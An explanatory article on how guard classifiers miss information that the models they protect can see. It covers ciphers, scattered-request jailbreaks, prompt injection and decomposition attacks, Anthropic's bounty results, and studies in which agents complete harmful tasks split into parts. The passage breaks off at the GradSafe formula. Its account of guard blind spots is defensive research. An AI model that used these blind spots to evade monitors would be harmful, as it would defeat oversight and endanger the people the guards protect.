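# Information gaps between guard classifiers and the models they protect

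## What a guard classifier is and what it gets to see

A guard classifier, or guard, is a model that checks the inputs or outputs of another AI model and allows them, blocks them or flags them for review. The guarded model is usually a large language model. It may be a chatbot or an agent, which is a language model that runs in a loop and can call software tools such as a search engine or an email program. Cloud companies sell guards as services, and several AI developers publish guards that anyone can download.

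A guard classifier often has access to only part of the information available to the model it protects. An information gap is anything relevant to the guard's verdict that the model has and the guard lacks. These gaps lead guards to let harmful material through and to block harmless material.

### Why developers add a second model

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but some people can get around this training. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) calls the training brittle and treats an outside monitor as the layer of defence behind it. Two common attacks are jailbreaks, in which a user tries to get a model to produce what its safeguards forbid, and prompt injections, in which text gets a model to follow instructions it should not follow. In an indirect prompt injection, someone other than the user plants the instruction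 in a web page, email or document that the model reads.

Vendors classify attacks on language models differently. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* counts any specially crafted command in the prompt as an injection, whoever typed it. Microsoft's *Prompt Shields* classifies attacks by who carries them out, with users attacking through the prompt and third parties through documents. Microsoft's division is more useful here because it shows which text a guard would have to receive to catch the attack.

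The other reason to use a separate model is that it can need less computing. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the traditional guard as a classifier that learns from thousands of labelled examples and then runs quickly with little computing, but has to be retrained when the policy changes. The gpt-oss-safeguard models instead take a written policy along with the content and reason about whether the policy covers it, which makes them more flexible but slower. OpenAI uses both kinds internally. In areas such as biology and self-harm, small classifiers pick out content that might matter, and a reasoning model then reviews it. Even so, safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of total computing in some of the company's launches.

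Most guards are small. *GuardReasoner* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compares its guard with fourteen open models, thirteen of which had between 2 and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. Small size does not hurt performance much on the standard tests. The paper's 8-billion-parameter guard beat GPT-4o, a much more general model prompted to reason step by step, by an average of 5.74 points on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms.

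### One request, step by step

A guard can check the user's prompt, the model's reply, a tool call (an action the model asks software to carry out) or a tool output (what the software returns). Microsoft offers all four checks for agents on its Foundry platform, though the two tool checks are still in preview. AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* lists the same four for Amazon's cloud, and OpenAI's kit for building agents includes input, output and tool guardrails.

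Suppose a developer puts a guard at all four positions, and each guard receives only the item at its own position. A user asks the model to send a museum's Friday opening time to their sister, Ana. The request is harmless.

| Message | What happens | The guarded model has | The guard there receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | The user mentions Ana and gives her address; the model acknowledges it | Messages 1–2 | Each message alone |
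| 3 | The user asks the model to look up the opening time and email it to Ana | Messages 1–3 | The request |
| 4 | The model proposes a web search | Messages 1–4 | The search query |
| 5 | The search returns the museum's page | Messages 1–5 | The text of the page |
| 6 | The model proposes an email | Messages 1–6 | An address and one sentence about a museum |
| 7 | The email program confirms that the email has gone | Messages 1–7 | The confirmation |
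| 8 | The model reports back to the user | Messages 1–8 | The report |

Throughout, the guarded model also has the developer's standing instructions and any reasoning it wrote along the way.

At message 6, the guard on tool calls has no evidence that the user wanted an email sent or that the address belongs to a sister. It will probably allow the email anyway, since a museum's opening time is harmless whoever reads it. If the email contained a payroll file instead, the guard would not have enough information to decide, because whether the file may be sent depends on who asked for it. The request is in message 3 if it came from the user, and in message 5 if somebody planted it on the web page.

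Many systems have fewer guards than this. Microsoft describes an agent with a violence filter on user input and final output but not on tool calls or tool responses. The agent's settings fully override those of the underlying model, so nothing scans the tool calls or responses for violence. By contrast, the Agent Control Specification, which Microsoft presents as an open standard, defines eight points at which a policy can inspect an agent. One comes just before each call to the model and covers the full context being sent. A guard at that point would have seen messages 1 to 5 but not the email, which the model had not yet written.

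### Trace, view, cadence and score

Pramod and colleagues describe these arrangements with a notation they devised for a benchmark of misuse monitors. A message *m* has a sender, a receiver and content. The trace τ = (*m*₁, …, *m*ₙ) is the full ordered record of user messages, model messages, tool calls and tool outputs. The view V(τ) ⊆ τ is the part of the trace that the guard receives when it decides. The cadence C(τ) ⊆ {1, …, *n*} is the set of positions at which the guard runs. At each of these positions, a function *f* scores how suspicious the interaction looks, and the guard flags the trace the first time the score reaches a threshold θ.

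In the museum example, the guard on tool calls has the cadence {4, 6}, and at position 6 its view is {*m*₆}. Its information gap is *m*₁, *m*₃ and *m*₅, because *m*₂ and *m*₄ are barely relevant to the verdict.

When a guard runs matters separately from what it can see. A guard that ran only at message 8 could see the whole trace and still be too late, because the email was sent two messages earlier and, as Pramod and colleagues point out, nobody can recall leaked data.

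AWS's interface returns a score between 0 and 1 and lets the developer set the threshold, while Google's Model Armor offers three confidence levels. Recall is the share of harmful cases that the guard catches at a given threshold, and the false negative rate is the share that it misses. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate. Google Cloud warns that its most sensitive setting carries a high risk of blocking harmless content, and advises developers to start with one of the other two.

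Another measure, AUC, covers all thresholds at once. It is the chance that a guard scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one, counting ties as half. A perfect guard has an AUC of 1, and one that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5.

### How a fact goes missing

The simplest cause of a gap is that nobody passed the information to the guard. AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content* describes how a developer can tag the parts of a prompt that need checking. If a prompt contains any of these tags, the guard ignores all the text outside them. AWS suggests that a chatbot's developer may want to check only the current user input, because earlier checks may already have covered the history. In a system that answers from retrieved documents (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG), the developer may want to check only the user's question, because the search results come from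 trusted sources. Both choices save money and time. But a guard that checks one message at a time never checks the conversation as a whole, and a guard that skips search results will miss anything malicious that somebody plants in a trusted source.

Software between an application and its guard can also limit what the guard sees. Meta's Llama Guard models use a template with room for several turns of conversation. Mozilla.ai's *Llama Guard* describes a programming library that wraps one generation of these models and accepts only a single user prompt and at most one reply per call. Research on guards often assumes the same limited input. Liu and colleagues, for example, define the guard's task as a function of one prompt and one response.

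Length limits are another cause. Most filters in Google Cloud's Model Armor read up to 65,536 tokens, which are word fragments of about four characters each. If a longer text produces no match, the filter reports that it skipped detection instead of reporting "no match found". An application that blocks only on a match will therefore let the text through with at least part of it unread. Model Armor also skips files above 4 megabytes and scans only the first 256 web links. When text exceeds the limit in an older preview edition of Microsoft's *Prompt Shields*, the service returns an error, which a developer is likely to notice.

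A guard sometimes fails to use information it has been given. This is not strictly an information gap, but the errors look the same from outside. Pramod and colleagues ran Google's Gemma 4 as a monitor on traces with planted instructions, giving it the whole conversation so far under two different prompts. Its AUC was 0.52, barely better than chance, when it was prompted to judge the intent of the tasks in the conversation, and 0.985 when it was prompted to judge the agent's current action. The harmless traces also contained planted instructions, but the agent had declined to follow them, so a monitor that reacted to the planted text would react to harmful and harmless traces alike. The agent's behaviour distinguished the two groups, and the monitor could see that behaviour under both prompts.

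Model Armor has a similar limitation. It does not decode encoded text, so its filter receives only the encoded characters, while a capable guarded model may well be able to read them.

The right fix depends on the cause. Passing more of the trace helps with the first two causes, but it would not have helped the monitor with the AUC of 0.52, which already had all of it.

### The limit that a missing fact sets

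Better training cannot make up for a decisive fact that is missing from the view. Suppose a harmful trace τₕ and a harmless trace τ₀ give the same view, so that V(τₕ) = V(τ₀). The guard computes its score only from the view, so *f*(V(τₕ)) = *f*(V(τ₀)) for any function *f*. A larger guard or a better-written policy changes *f*, but the two scores stay equal. (If the guard is randomized, it draws both scores from the same distribution.) At every threshold, the guard therefore flags such harmful and harmless cases at the same rate, so its recall on them equals its false positive rate, and its AUC on them is 0.5.

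In a hypothetical example, a guard on tool calls receives 1,000 proposals to send a file that all look identical to it. Users asked for 990 of them, and a planted instruction caused the other 10. If the guard blocks everything, it stops all 10 bad proposals but also the 990 that users wanted. If it allows everything, it misses all 10 and is still right 99% of the time, so accuracy is a poor way to judge a guard against rare harms. Blocking one proposal in ten at random would, on average, stop one bad proposal and 99 good ones.

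Given what it sees, the guard can do no better than block all 1,000 proposals or none. Each has a 1% chance of being harmful, so the guard should block them all if one leaked file does more damage than 99 needless refusals, and none otherwise.

One solution is to get the missing fact from elsewhere. OpenAI's agent tools, for example, can pause a run until a person approves or rejects a sensitive action. The user knows whether they asked for the file to be sent. But stopping 10 bad emails this way takes 1,000 interruptions, and people who have approved a few hundred harmless requests may stop reading them.

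Suppose instead that the developer adds the user's latest message to the view. In 950 of the 990 legitimate cases the message plainly asks the model to send the file. In the other 40 the user wrote something vaguer, such as an instruction to deal with the matter, and the users in the 10 injected cases wrote messages just as vague. The guard can now clear 950 proposals and has 50 left that look alike. Blocking those 50 catches all 10 harmful ones at a false positive rate of 40 in 990, or about 4%. The AUC over the whole set rises to 0.98, because a harmful case now outscores 950 of the 990 harmless ones and ties with the remaining 40:

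950/990 + ½ × 40/990 ≈ 0.98

More generally, if every harmful trace looks the same to the guard as a fraction *s* of the harmless ones, and the guard separates all the rest perfectly, the best possible AUC is 1 − *s*/2. Among the 50 leftover cases, the AUC is still 0.5. A guard can therefore have a high overall AUC while doing no better than chance on a small group of cases, and an attacker who learns which cases those are has a strong incentive to produce more of them. The 4% in the example describes ordinary traffic, which an attacker's traffic doesn't have to resemble.

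Developers should pass an ideal guard everything, because it can ignore any text it doesn't need and so never does worse with more. Real guards are not as good at ignoring extra text. They can lose accuracy on long inputs, and Pramod and colleagues cite work by Arike and colleagues (2026) which found that monitors often do better with less information. A guard may also have less computing power than the model it protects. According to NVIDIA (2025), Meta made Llama Guard 4 by cutting down Llama 4 Scout, one of the models the guard is meant to protect.

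### What common guards accept

A developer can pass a guard only the inputs its interface accepts. The table describes five widely used guards, based on documentation available in late 2026.

| Guard | Conversation | Documents and tool outputs | Length limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Armor (Google Cloud) | One prompt or one reply at a time, with no history | Text from PDF, Word, PowerPoint, Excel and plain-text files | 65,536 tokens for most filters |
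| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | User and agent turns; the verdict covers only the last message | No separate place | None on Meta's model page |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 (Meta) | One string of text | Only as that string | 512 tokens |
| Prompt Shields (Microsoft) | The user's prompt | A separate field for documents | 10,000 characters in preview documentation |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI) | A written policy with a message, a reply or a full chat | Only as part of the text under review | None in the launch announcement |

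PromptLayer's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, a third-party directory page, lists a context window of 163,800 tokens for Llama Guard 4, but this figure warrants some caution because Meta's own page does not include it. The limit listed for Prompt Shields comes from the older preview edition, which allowed 10,000 characters for the prompt and another 10,000 for the documents. TrueFoundry, which builds Prompt Shields into its own product, gives a limit of 10,000 characters per request and checks only requests, not the model's replies.

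Llama Prompt Guard 2, a classifier with 22 or 86 million parameters that labels a string as benign or malicious, has the tightest input limit, at 512 tokens, or roughly a page of text. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* recommends that developers split longer prompts into segments and scan them in parallel. Splitting ensures that the end of a long prompt gets read, but it leaves a smaller problem, because the classifier judges each segment without seeing the others.

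Separate fields for outside material are useful because they show where a piece of text came from. According to Mozilla.ai's *Azure Prompt Shields*, the documents field of Microsoft's service is meant for retrieved documents, tool outputs and other context that goes to the model. IBM's Granite Guardian can compare a reply with the documents it is based on, and a tool call with the user's query and the available tools. Mozilla.ai's *GraniteGuardian* shows the documents and the tool list as separate inputs. These checks are meant to find unsupported claims and faulty tool calls, but a well-formed tool call can still carry out a planted instruction.

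Llama Guard 4 has only two roles in its template, user and agent, so a developer who wants to include a tool output has to put it under one of them. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* requires the user's message to be present whenever the guard classifies the agent's answer, because the message provides important context. Model Armor instead inspects each prompt and each response separately.

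## Guards that judge the prompt and the reply separately

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also first used guards that checked prompts and replies separately. It later found attacks that exploited the separation, built a guard that judges both together, and paid outsiders to attack each design. The results give an estimate of how much judging both together helps, but the estimate is quite uncertain.

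### One classifier for each side

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the original design. The constitution is a list of rules, in ordinary language, for what content the model may and may not produce. Language models use the rules to write harmful and harmless example conversations, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on these examples. The 2025 experiments dealt with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. To update a guard, Anthropic edits the rules and retrains. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company still worked this way in 2026, when it revised a constitution so that its biology classifier would block fewer harmless requests.

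The input classifier receives everything that goes into the guarded model, including any standing instructions and the earlier turns of the conversation, and gives one verdict before the model starts to answer. The output classifier receives only the reply. Users see the reply as the model writes it, so a verdict at the end would come too late. Instead, the classifier estimates after every token whether the complete reply will be harmful, and the system cuts the reply off if the estimate passes a threshold. Together the two classifiers cover the whole conversation, but neither compares the reply with the prompt that led to it.

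In 1,000 exchanges that Sharma and colleagues sampled from Claude.ai, the input averaged 19,323 tokens and the reply 607, so the output classifier had to process only about 3% of the text.

Because some replies make no sense without the prompt, Sharma and colleagues trained the input classifier to block any prompt that sets up a code with the model or otherwise makes the reply impossible to understand on its own. This rule applies whatever the code is for, so the classifier should also block a prompt that starts a harmless cipher game.

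The design resisted attacks well at first. In a two-month bounty programme, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on a prototype, and none found a single strategy that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, which made it unusable as a product. A later version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation.

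When Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of the attackers' prompts, about 14% succeeded against a model with only its own refusal training. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%. The output classifier stopped about three-quarters of the attacks that the input classifier had missed, without receiving the prompts. A guard can catch many attacks from the reply alone because many harmful replies look harmful on their own.

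This weakness showed in February 2025, when Anthropic opened a guarded model to the public for a week. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people took part in more than 300,000 chats. Four of them got answers to all eight forbidden questions, one by using a universal jailbreak, a strategy that works on most forbidden questions in a field. The most successful approaches included using ciphers to get past the output classifier and replacing harmful words with innocent ones. A guard that receives only the reply cannot detect a second meaning that the user gave a word in the prompt.

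### What fell between the two classifiers

Government testers found similar problems. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes work with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, whose red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it) had access to several versions of the classifiers. One universal jailbreak encoded harmful conversations in a way the classifiers did not detect. In response, Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of patching that one attack. It did not name the new structure, but the guard it described four months later is consistent with that change.

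*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) sorts the attacks that beat the separate classifiers into two classes. One is the reconstruction attack, in which the user scatters pieces of a forbidden request through a longer text and has the model put them together. The input classifier receives every piece, but it fails because each looks harmless alone and the classifier, unlike the guarded model, does not join them. The joined request may first appear in the reply, after the input classifier has given its verdict.

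In an output obfuscation attack, the user gets the model to disguise its reply. If the key to the disguise is only in the prompt, the output classifier has a true information gap, which limits it however capable it is. Cunningham and colleagues point out that many disguises, such as standard encodings, need no key from the prompt. A more capable output classifier could deal with those. Attackers can also combine the two classes of attack, hiding the request from the input classifier and the answer from the output classifier.

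Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* traces part of the problem to judging the prompt and the reply separately when the attack depends on how they relate. A hypothetical case shows why adding a second narrow guard doesn't solve this. Suppose some prompts set up a secret vocabulary and others ask for help with dinner, and the model replies with either a recipe or a bedtime story. Only a recipe that follows the secret vocabulary is harmful, because its ingredients stand for something else. The system blocks an exchange if either classifier flags it. To stop the harmful combination, the input classifier has to block every secret vocabulary, including a harmless one for a child's spy story, or the output classifier has to block every recipe, including a harmless one for dinner. A guard that receives both the prompt and the reply can block the harmful combination and allow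 the other three.

Anthropic's rule against codes is an example of the first option. It works as long as the input classifier recognizes when someone is setting up a code, but a good attacker will try to disguise the setup.

These attacks make the protected model perform worse, because it has to decode its instructions and disguise its answers. Cunningham and colleagues measured the loss with Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The model got 74.2% right normally, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. Both attacks broke up the request and disguised the answer, but neither used a disguise that depended on the prompt, so how much that kind of disguise would reduce performance is unknown. The gap between 49% and 32.3% worried Cunningham and colleagues, since it suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce performance even less.

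### How the exchange classifier works

An exchange classifier judges a reply together with the prompt and conversation that produced it. Like an input classifier, it first scores the prompt before the model has written anything. If the prompt passes, the model begins its reply, and the classifier receives the new tokens in batches. After each batch, it scores the entire conversation again, including the reply so far. If the score exceeds the threshold, the system stops the reply.

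Language models process text from left to right, and their intermediate results for a token do not change when more text follows it. A classifier that rescores a conversation every few words can therefore store these results, a technique called caching, and process only the new tokens each time. The average exchange from Claude.ai has 19,323 tokens of input and 607 of reply. A classifier that rescored it after every 50 tokens of reply would score it 14 times, once for the prompt and 13 times during the reply. It would process about 275,000 tokens in total without a cache, but only 19,930 with one, because it would process each token once.

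Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, take this further by using the guarded model's cache. After each reply, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the conversation. The full conversation is already in the cache, so the check only needs to process the instruction and generate a few tokens. Because it runs after the reply, it can detect misuse but can't block that reply.

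Even with a cache, the exchange classifier needed about 50% more compute than the separate pair. Cunningham and colleagues attribute this to the size of the model processing the reply. The old output classifier was a small internal model, while the exchange classifier was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had previously handled only the prompts. The reply makes up only 3% of the text, which would suggest a smaller increase. Some of the extra compute may go to running many small batches, each of which the classifier has to relate to a long stored conversation.

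Cunningham and colleagues made the exchange classifier without special training, by running their standard input classifier through the reply as well as the prompt, and removed the output classifier. They expected this to help against reconstruction attacks because a model that joins scattered pieces often produces something that looks like a cipher, which the classifier had already learned to block. Disguised replies should also be easier to spot next to the prompt that explains the disguise.

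Like any guard that works while the model writes, an exchange classifier can stop a reply too late. Sharma and colleagues tested their output classifier for this on about 10,000 replies to attacks. They cut each blocked reply where the classifier would have stopped it, and in 117 cases the part the user would already have seen was harmful. One apparent universal jailbreak in their bounty programme turned out to be a software error that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the reply.

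### Thirteen vulnerabilities against two

Cunningham and colleagues compared the designs by having bounty participants look for a single strategy that would get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. Language models graded the answers against a checklist. An answer counted as harmful if it scored at least half as well as one from a model without safeguards, and an attack that got harmful answers to more than five questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability. Both systems used thresholds that refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, so neither was much stricter than the other.

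Participants found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in the separate classifiers over 695,000 queries, or 0.0187 per thousand queries. They found 2 in the exchange classifier over 226,000 queries, or 0.0088 per thousand. The first rate is 2.1 times the second. Cunningham and colleagues report a ratio of 2.2, and rounding in the query counts is too small to explain the difference, but the difference is minor compared with the uncertainty in the vulnerability counts.

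The result is in the expected direction, but it is based on only 15 vulnerabilities and could easily be due to chance. One more vulnerability against the exchange classifier would have lowered the ratio to 1.4, and one fewer would have raised it to 4.2. If the two systems were equally robust, and each vulnerability was equally likely to turn up in any query, the exchange classifier would be expected to account for between three and four of the 15, because it received about a quarter of all queries. It would account for two or fewer about one time in four.

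There is even less data on universal jailbreaks. Four attacks on the separate classifiers got answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours of work, and one attack on the exchange classifier did so after 100 hours. Per query, the separate classifiers had only 1.3 times as many universal jailbreaks. The difference in hours is larger, but a single case cannot show what is typical, and the participants reported their own hours. The time also depends heavily on who is attacking. Computer Weekly reports that the UK institute's red-teamers needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak in earlier models and several hours in later ones, far less than the bounty participants reported.

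The two systems also guarded different models, with the separate classifiers on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the exchange classifier on Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this matters much, because the earlier work showed that the classifiers provided most of the protection. The replayed attacks support that finding, since refusal training alone cut the success rate only from about 16% to 14%. But a more capable model may also be better at following a complicated disguise, which would make attacks harder for the exchange classifier to block and its result more impressive. Stronger refusals in the newer model would have the opposite effect.

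A bigger problem for the comparison is that the exchange classifier is larger than the output classifier and also receives the prompt. Either difference could have reduced the number of vulnerabilities. The published comparison doesn't include an output classifier of the same size as the exchange classifier but without the prompt, which would have separated the two effects.

Even the number of queries depends partly on the guard. Cunningham and colleagues counted only queries from users whom the classifiers had refused more than 5% of the time, to leave out people who were using the free access for other purposes. A guard that refuses different people therefore also changes the query count used to calculate its vulnerabilities per query.

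Refusal rates on ordinary traffic are better evidence. In the first week after each system went live, the separate classifiers refused 0.073% of queries and the exchange classifier refused 0.038%. The exchange classifier refused about half as often, yet participants found fewer ways past it. If it had only been stricter, it would have refused more. Seeing the prompt and reply together can improve both results, as in the recipe example, but a larger model could do so too, and the traffic may have changed between the two weeks.

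### Paying for the wider view

A 50% increase in compute is hard to accept for a check that runs on every conversation, so Cunningham and colleagues reduced it with a cascade. A small exchange classifier screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a large one, which makes the final decision. Both receive the prompt and the reply together. The small classifier can raise many false alarms without annoying users, because a false alarm leads to another check instead of a refusal. Its threshold was low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from Anthropic's internal tests. At that threshold, about 10% of ordinary traffic went on to the large classifier.

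The small classifier cost about a third as much to run as the large one. If the large one costs 1 unit per exchange, the average cost of the cascade is

1/3 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.43

The small classifier accounts for about 77% of that, which matches the share Cunningham and colleagues report. By this arithmetic, the cascade should use 2.3 times less compute than running the large classifier on everything.

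The reported reduction in compute relative to the original exchange classifier was larger, at a factor of 5.4, but the cascade accounts for less than half of it. Cunningham and colleagues had also moved to a newer model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and improved the software around it. The new large classifier alone used a third of the original's compute, which leaves a factor of 1.8 for the cascade. This is somewhat less than the calculated saving, and the researchers do not explain why.

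| System | Cost, with the separate pair at 100 | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries by red-teamers | Refusals in ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |

The cascade cost much less than the separate classifiers, but those classifiers ran on older models. If the newer model and software had made them 3 times cheaper too, they would have cost about 33 on the same scale. On that assumption, the cascade has a wider view than either separate classifier and costs slightly less than the two together.

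An attacker can get past a cascade by fooling either classifier. The large classifier can't catch attacks the small one misses because it never receives them. If the small classifier catches 98% of attacks and the large one catches 95% of those it receives, the system catches 93%. Harmless users benefit because the system refuses an exchange only when both classifiers flag it. About 10% of traffic went to the large classifier, but the system refused only 0.036% of all traffic, or roughly one in 280 of the exchanges the large classifier checked.

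The red-teaming revealed no overall loss of robustness. It found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, or 0.0088 per thousand, practically the same rate as for the exchange classifier. Together, the two systems had 7 vulnerabilities in 795,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the separate classifiers. If all three systems were equally robust, a split this favourable to the two with the wider view would occur about one time in 13. This is stronger evidence than the first comparison alone, though it combines results from different models and rules.

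Before the test of the cascade, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old ones, with their grading checklists, to practise on. It also raised the top reward to $35,000 and paid less for attacks that answered only some of the questions. Practice material makes attacks easier to develop, while lower pay for partial success gives people less reason to report it. These changes could raise or lower the count, so the close match between the two rates may be a coincidence.

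Participants took an average of 33 hours to find each high-risk vulnerability in the cascade, less than for the exchange classifier. No attack in the bounty programme got the model to answer all eight questions in about as much detail as an unguarded model would. But expert red-teamers working outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort. The bounty result therefore understates what a determined group with better tools could do.

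The final system in the same paper replaces the small classifier with a probe that uses the guarded model's internal activations. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that no red-teamer had yet found a universal jailbreak for this system. A month later, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against what it called the best defended systems.

Both classifiers in the cascade had access to the prompt and the reply, so the experts' jailbreaks did not depend on a guard receiving only one of them. The small classifier may have let the exchanges through, or the large one may have received both the disguise and its key and failed to connect them.

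## Guards that miss earlier turns of the conversation

An exchange classifier receives the whole conversation, but many guards check one message at a time. Google's Model Armor, for example, inspects each prompt without any conversation history. Such a guard can classify every message correctly and still miss harm that only appears when the messages are read together.

### How harm builds up over several messages

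Suppose a book club runs a chatbot that may discuss a mystery novel but must not reveal the murderer. A guard checks each user message on its own. One user asks what the novel is about, then whom the detective suspects first, then how her suspicions change, and finally, "And then?" In another conversation, a user might send the same two words to ask for the next step of a recipe. The guard receives identical text, so it has to give both messages the same score.

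This is an example of gradual escalation, in which a user starts from an innocent subject and moves toward a forbidden one in small steps. In a decomposition attack, as Pramod and colleagues define it, the user splits a harmful task into messages that are harmful only together. Another member of the book club might ask who had a key to the greenhouse, who missed dinner and who is left-handed, when only one character fits all three answers. A single-message guard has some chance of catching escalation because a late message often comes close to the forbidden subject, but a decomposed task may contain no such message.

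A user can also ask the three questions in separate chats, or from separate accounts, and compare the answers offline. Then a guard gets only one question, even if it receives the whole conversation. Attackers already split up requests this way. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a spying campaign against thirty targets in which the attackers gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, small tasks that looked like defensive security work. Anthropic identified the campaign by piecing together evidence from separate sessions.

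Earlier messages can also make a request look more innocent. "How does the poison work?" is alarming on its own but harmless in a discussion of a novel's plot. A guard that doesn't see the history will therefore block some harmless messages as well as miss harmful ones.

### Refusals with the history cleared

In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) measured how much decomposition weakens refusals. Their benchmark, DecompBench, contains 253 harmful tasks for agents that work with databases, code repositories, messaging systems and cloud storage. The tasks fall into eight categories, including data theft, financial crime and tampering with audit records. Each agent received every task twice, once as a single request and once as a series of subtasks, six on average. The researchers cleared the conversation history between subtasks to imitate an attacker who uses a different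 account for each one. Only the agent's changes to files and databases carried over.

Six of the seven agents refused 88% to 96% of the whole tasks but only 5.5% to 16.6% of the split tasks, even though a task counted as refused if the agent declined any part of it. The seventh agent, Qwen3-Coder-30B, refused 23.8% of the whole tasks and 1.8% of the split ones. The other six fully completed at most 2.8% of the whole tasks and 42.7% to 68.3% of the split ones. Most of the remaining failures came from mistakes in using the software, not from refusals.

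These agents were deciding whether to carry out requests themselves, but clearing the history gave them the same information as a guard that receives one message at a time. To check that the benchmark's subtasks were harmless in isolation, Kothamasu and colleagues also gave each one separately to three guards: Llama Guard 4, Qwen3Guard and Granite Guardian. The guards labelled about 97% of the subtasks harmless, and a human who reviewed 150 subtasks agreed with the guards' labels 95% to 99% of the time. The guards were right about nearly every message, but that would not have stopped most of the tasks. If a guard flags 3% of subtasks independently, it will flag at least one part of a six-part task only about 17% of the time.

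The main experiments do not show how many of the lost refusals would return if the agents kept their history. The whole and split versions differ in their wording as well as in how much history the agent has, and there was no run in which the agents received the same subtasks and kept their history.

A control experiment shows why attackers would split a task into parts. Kothamasu and colleagues gave the whole tasks to a small Llama model with its refusal training removed. The model didn't refuse any of the tasks, but it failed to complete any of them. An attacker needs a more capable model for tasks this difficult, and more capable models usually refuse when given the whole task at once.

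### Where history helped

JDPI, short for Jailbreak Detection with Prototype Inference, did much better with history. Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, built it around an encoder, a small model that turns a text into a list of numbers so that similar texts end up close together. They trained the encoder to move harmful and harmless examples apart, sorted each kind into clusters, and used the centre of each cluster as a prototype. For a new text, the detector measures the distance *d*ₕ to the nearest harmful prototype and the distance *d*ᵦ to the nearest harmless one. The score is

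*p* = exp(−*d*ₕ/*T*) / (exp(−*d*ₕ/*T*) + exp(−*d*ᵦ/*T*))

where *T* controls how sharply the score responds to a difference between the distances.

Qiu and Li tested the detector on 896 conversations from a public dataset. The attacks use ciphers that replace some words with others, and spread their instructions over several messages. Some of the harmless conversations contain toxic words but have innocent aims. In one condition, the detector scored each user message alone, and in the other, it scored each message together with all the user's earlier messages. In both conditions, a single score above the threshold flagged the conversation.

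With the conversation history, the detector's accuracy rose from 77.2% to 89.3%. False positives fell from 168 to 72 of the 328 harmless conversations (51.2% to 22.0%), and false negatives fell from 36 to 24 of the 568 harmful ones (6.3% to 4.2%). The drop in false positives accounted for eight-ninths of the total reduction in errors.

The false positive rate without history is so high partly because each conversation gives the detector several chances to make a mistake. A guard that wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages will flag about 18% of harmless 20-message conversations if its errors are independent. Access to the history can make each error less likely, but the number of chances stays the same.

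Some of the gain may come from the format of the text rather than the added information. Qiu and Li chose the detector's threshold using complete prompts, and a full conversation looks more like a complete prompt than a single message from the middle of it does. An ordinary classifier with the same encoder flagged every conversation, with or without the history, because its threshold was too far off for the history to make a difference.

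A test with phone agents isolates the missing information better. In *MobileGrail*, Zhang, Li and Chen (2026) built a guard that checks each tap or entry an agent proposes. The guard receives the user's request, the current screen, the proposed action and up to three earlier steps. It also keeps a running record of what the user has authorized, what nobody has authorized, and what the agent has finished so far.

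In one example, a user authorizes a payment to a number that the agent has to look up in a chat. The agent finds the number at step 2 and selects a recipient at step 6. By then, the chat is no longer among the three earlier steps that the guard sees, and the screen alone doesn't show whether the recipient is the right one.

Zhang and colleagues assembled 35 pairs of actions to test this. The two actions in each pair were the same, such as confirming a payment, but the user had authorized only one of them. The guard got a pair right if it blocked the unauthorized action and allowed the authorized one, so a guard that always blocked or always allowed would score zero. The guard got 22 pairs right with its full record and 7 without the part that covers authorization. Random guessing would get about 9 right.

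The guard without this part of the record still had the user's original request but lacked information the agent had found along the way, such as the number in the chat. The record may also have helped because a small model may pay more attention to what the user authorized if it has to write it down.

### Where single messages worked better

Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, found the opposite pattern with a different kind of detector. They tested GradSafe, which uses the guarded model itself. It adds a short word of agreement after the user's text and computes a gradient, which describes how the model's parameters would have to change to make that agreement more likely. Unsafe prompts tend to produce gradients that point in similar directions. The score is the cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two directions match, between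 the new gradient *g*(*x*) and the average gradient for known unsafe prompts:

*S*(*x*) = cos(*g*(*x*), *g*ᵤₙₛₐfₑ)

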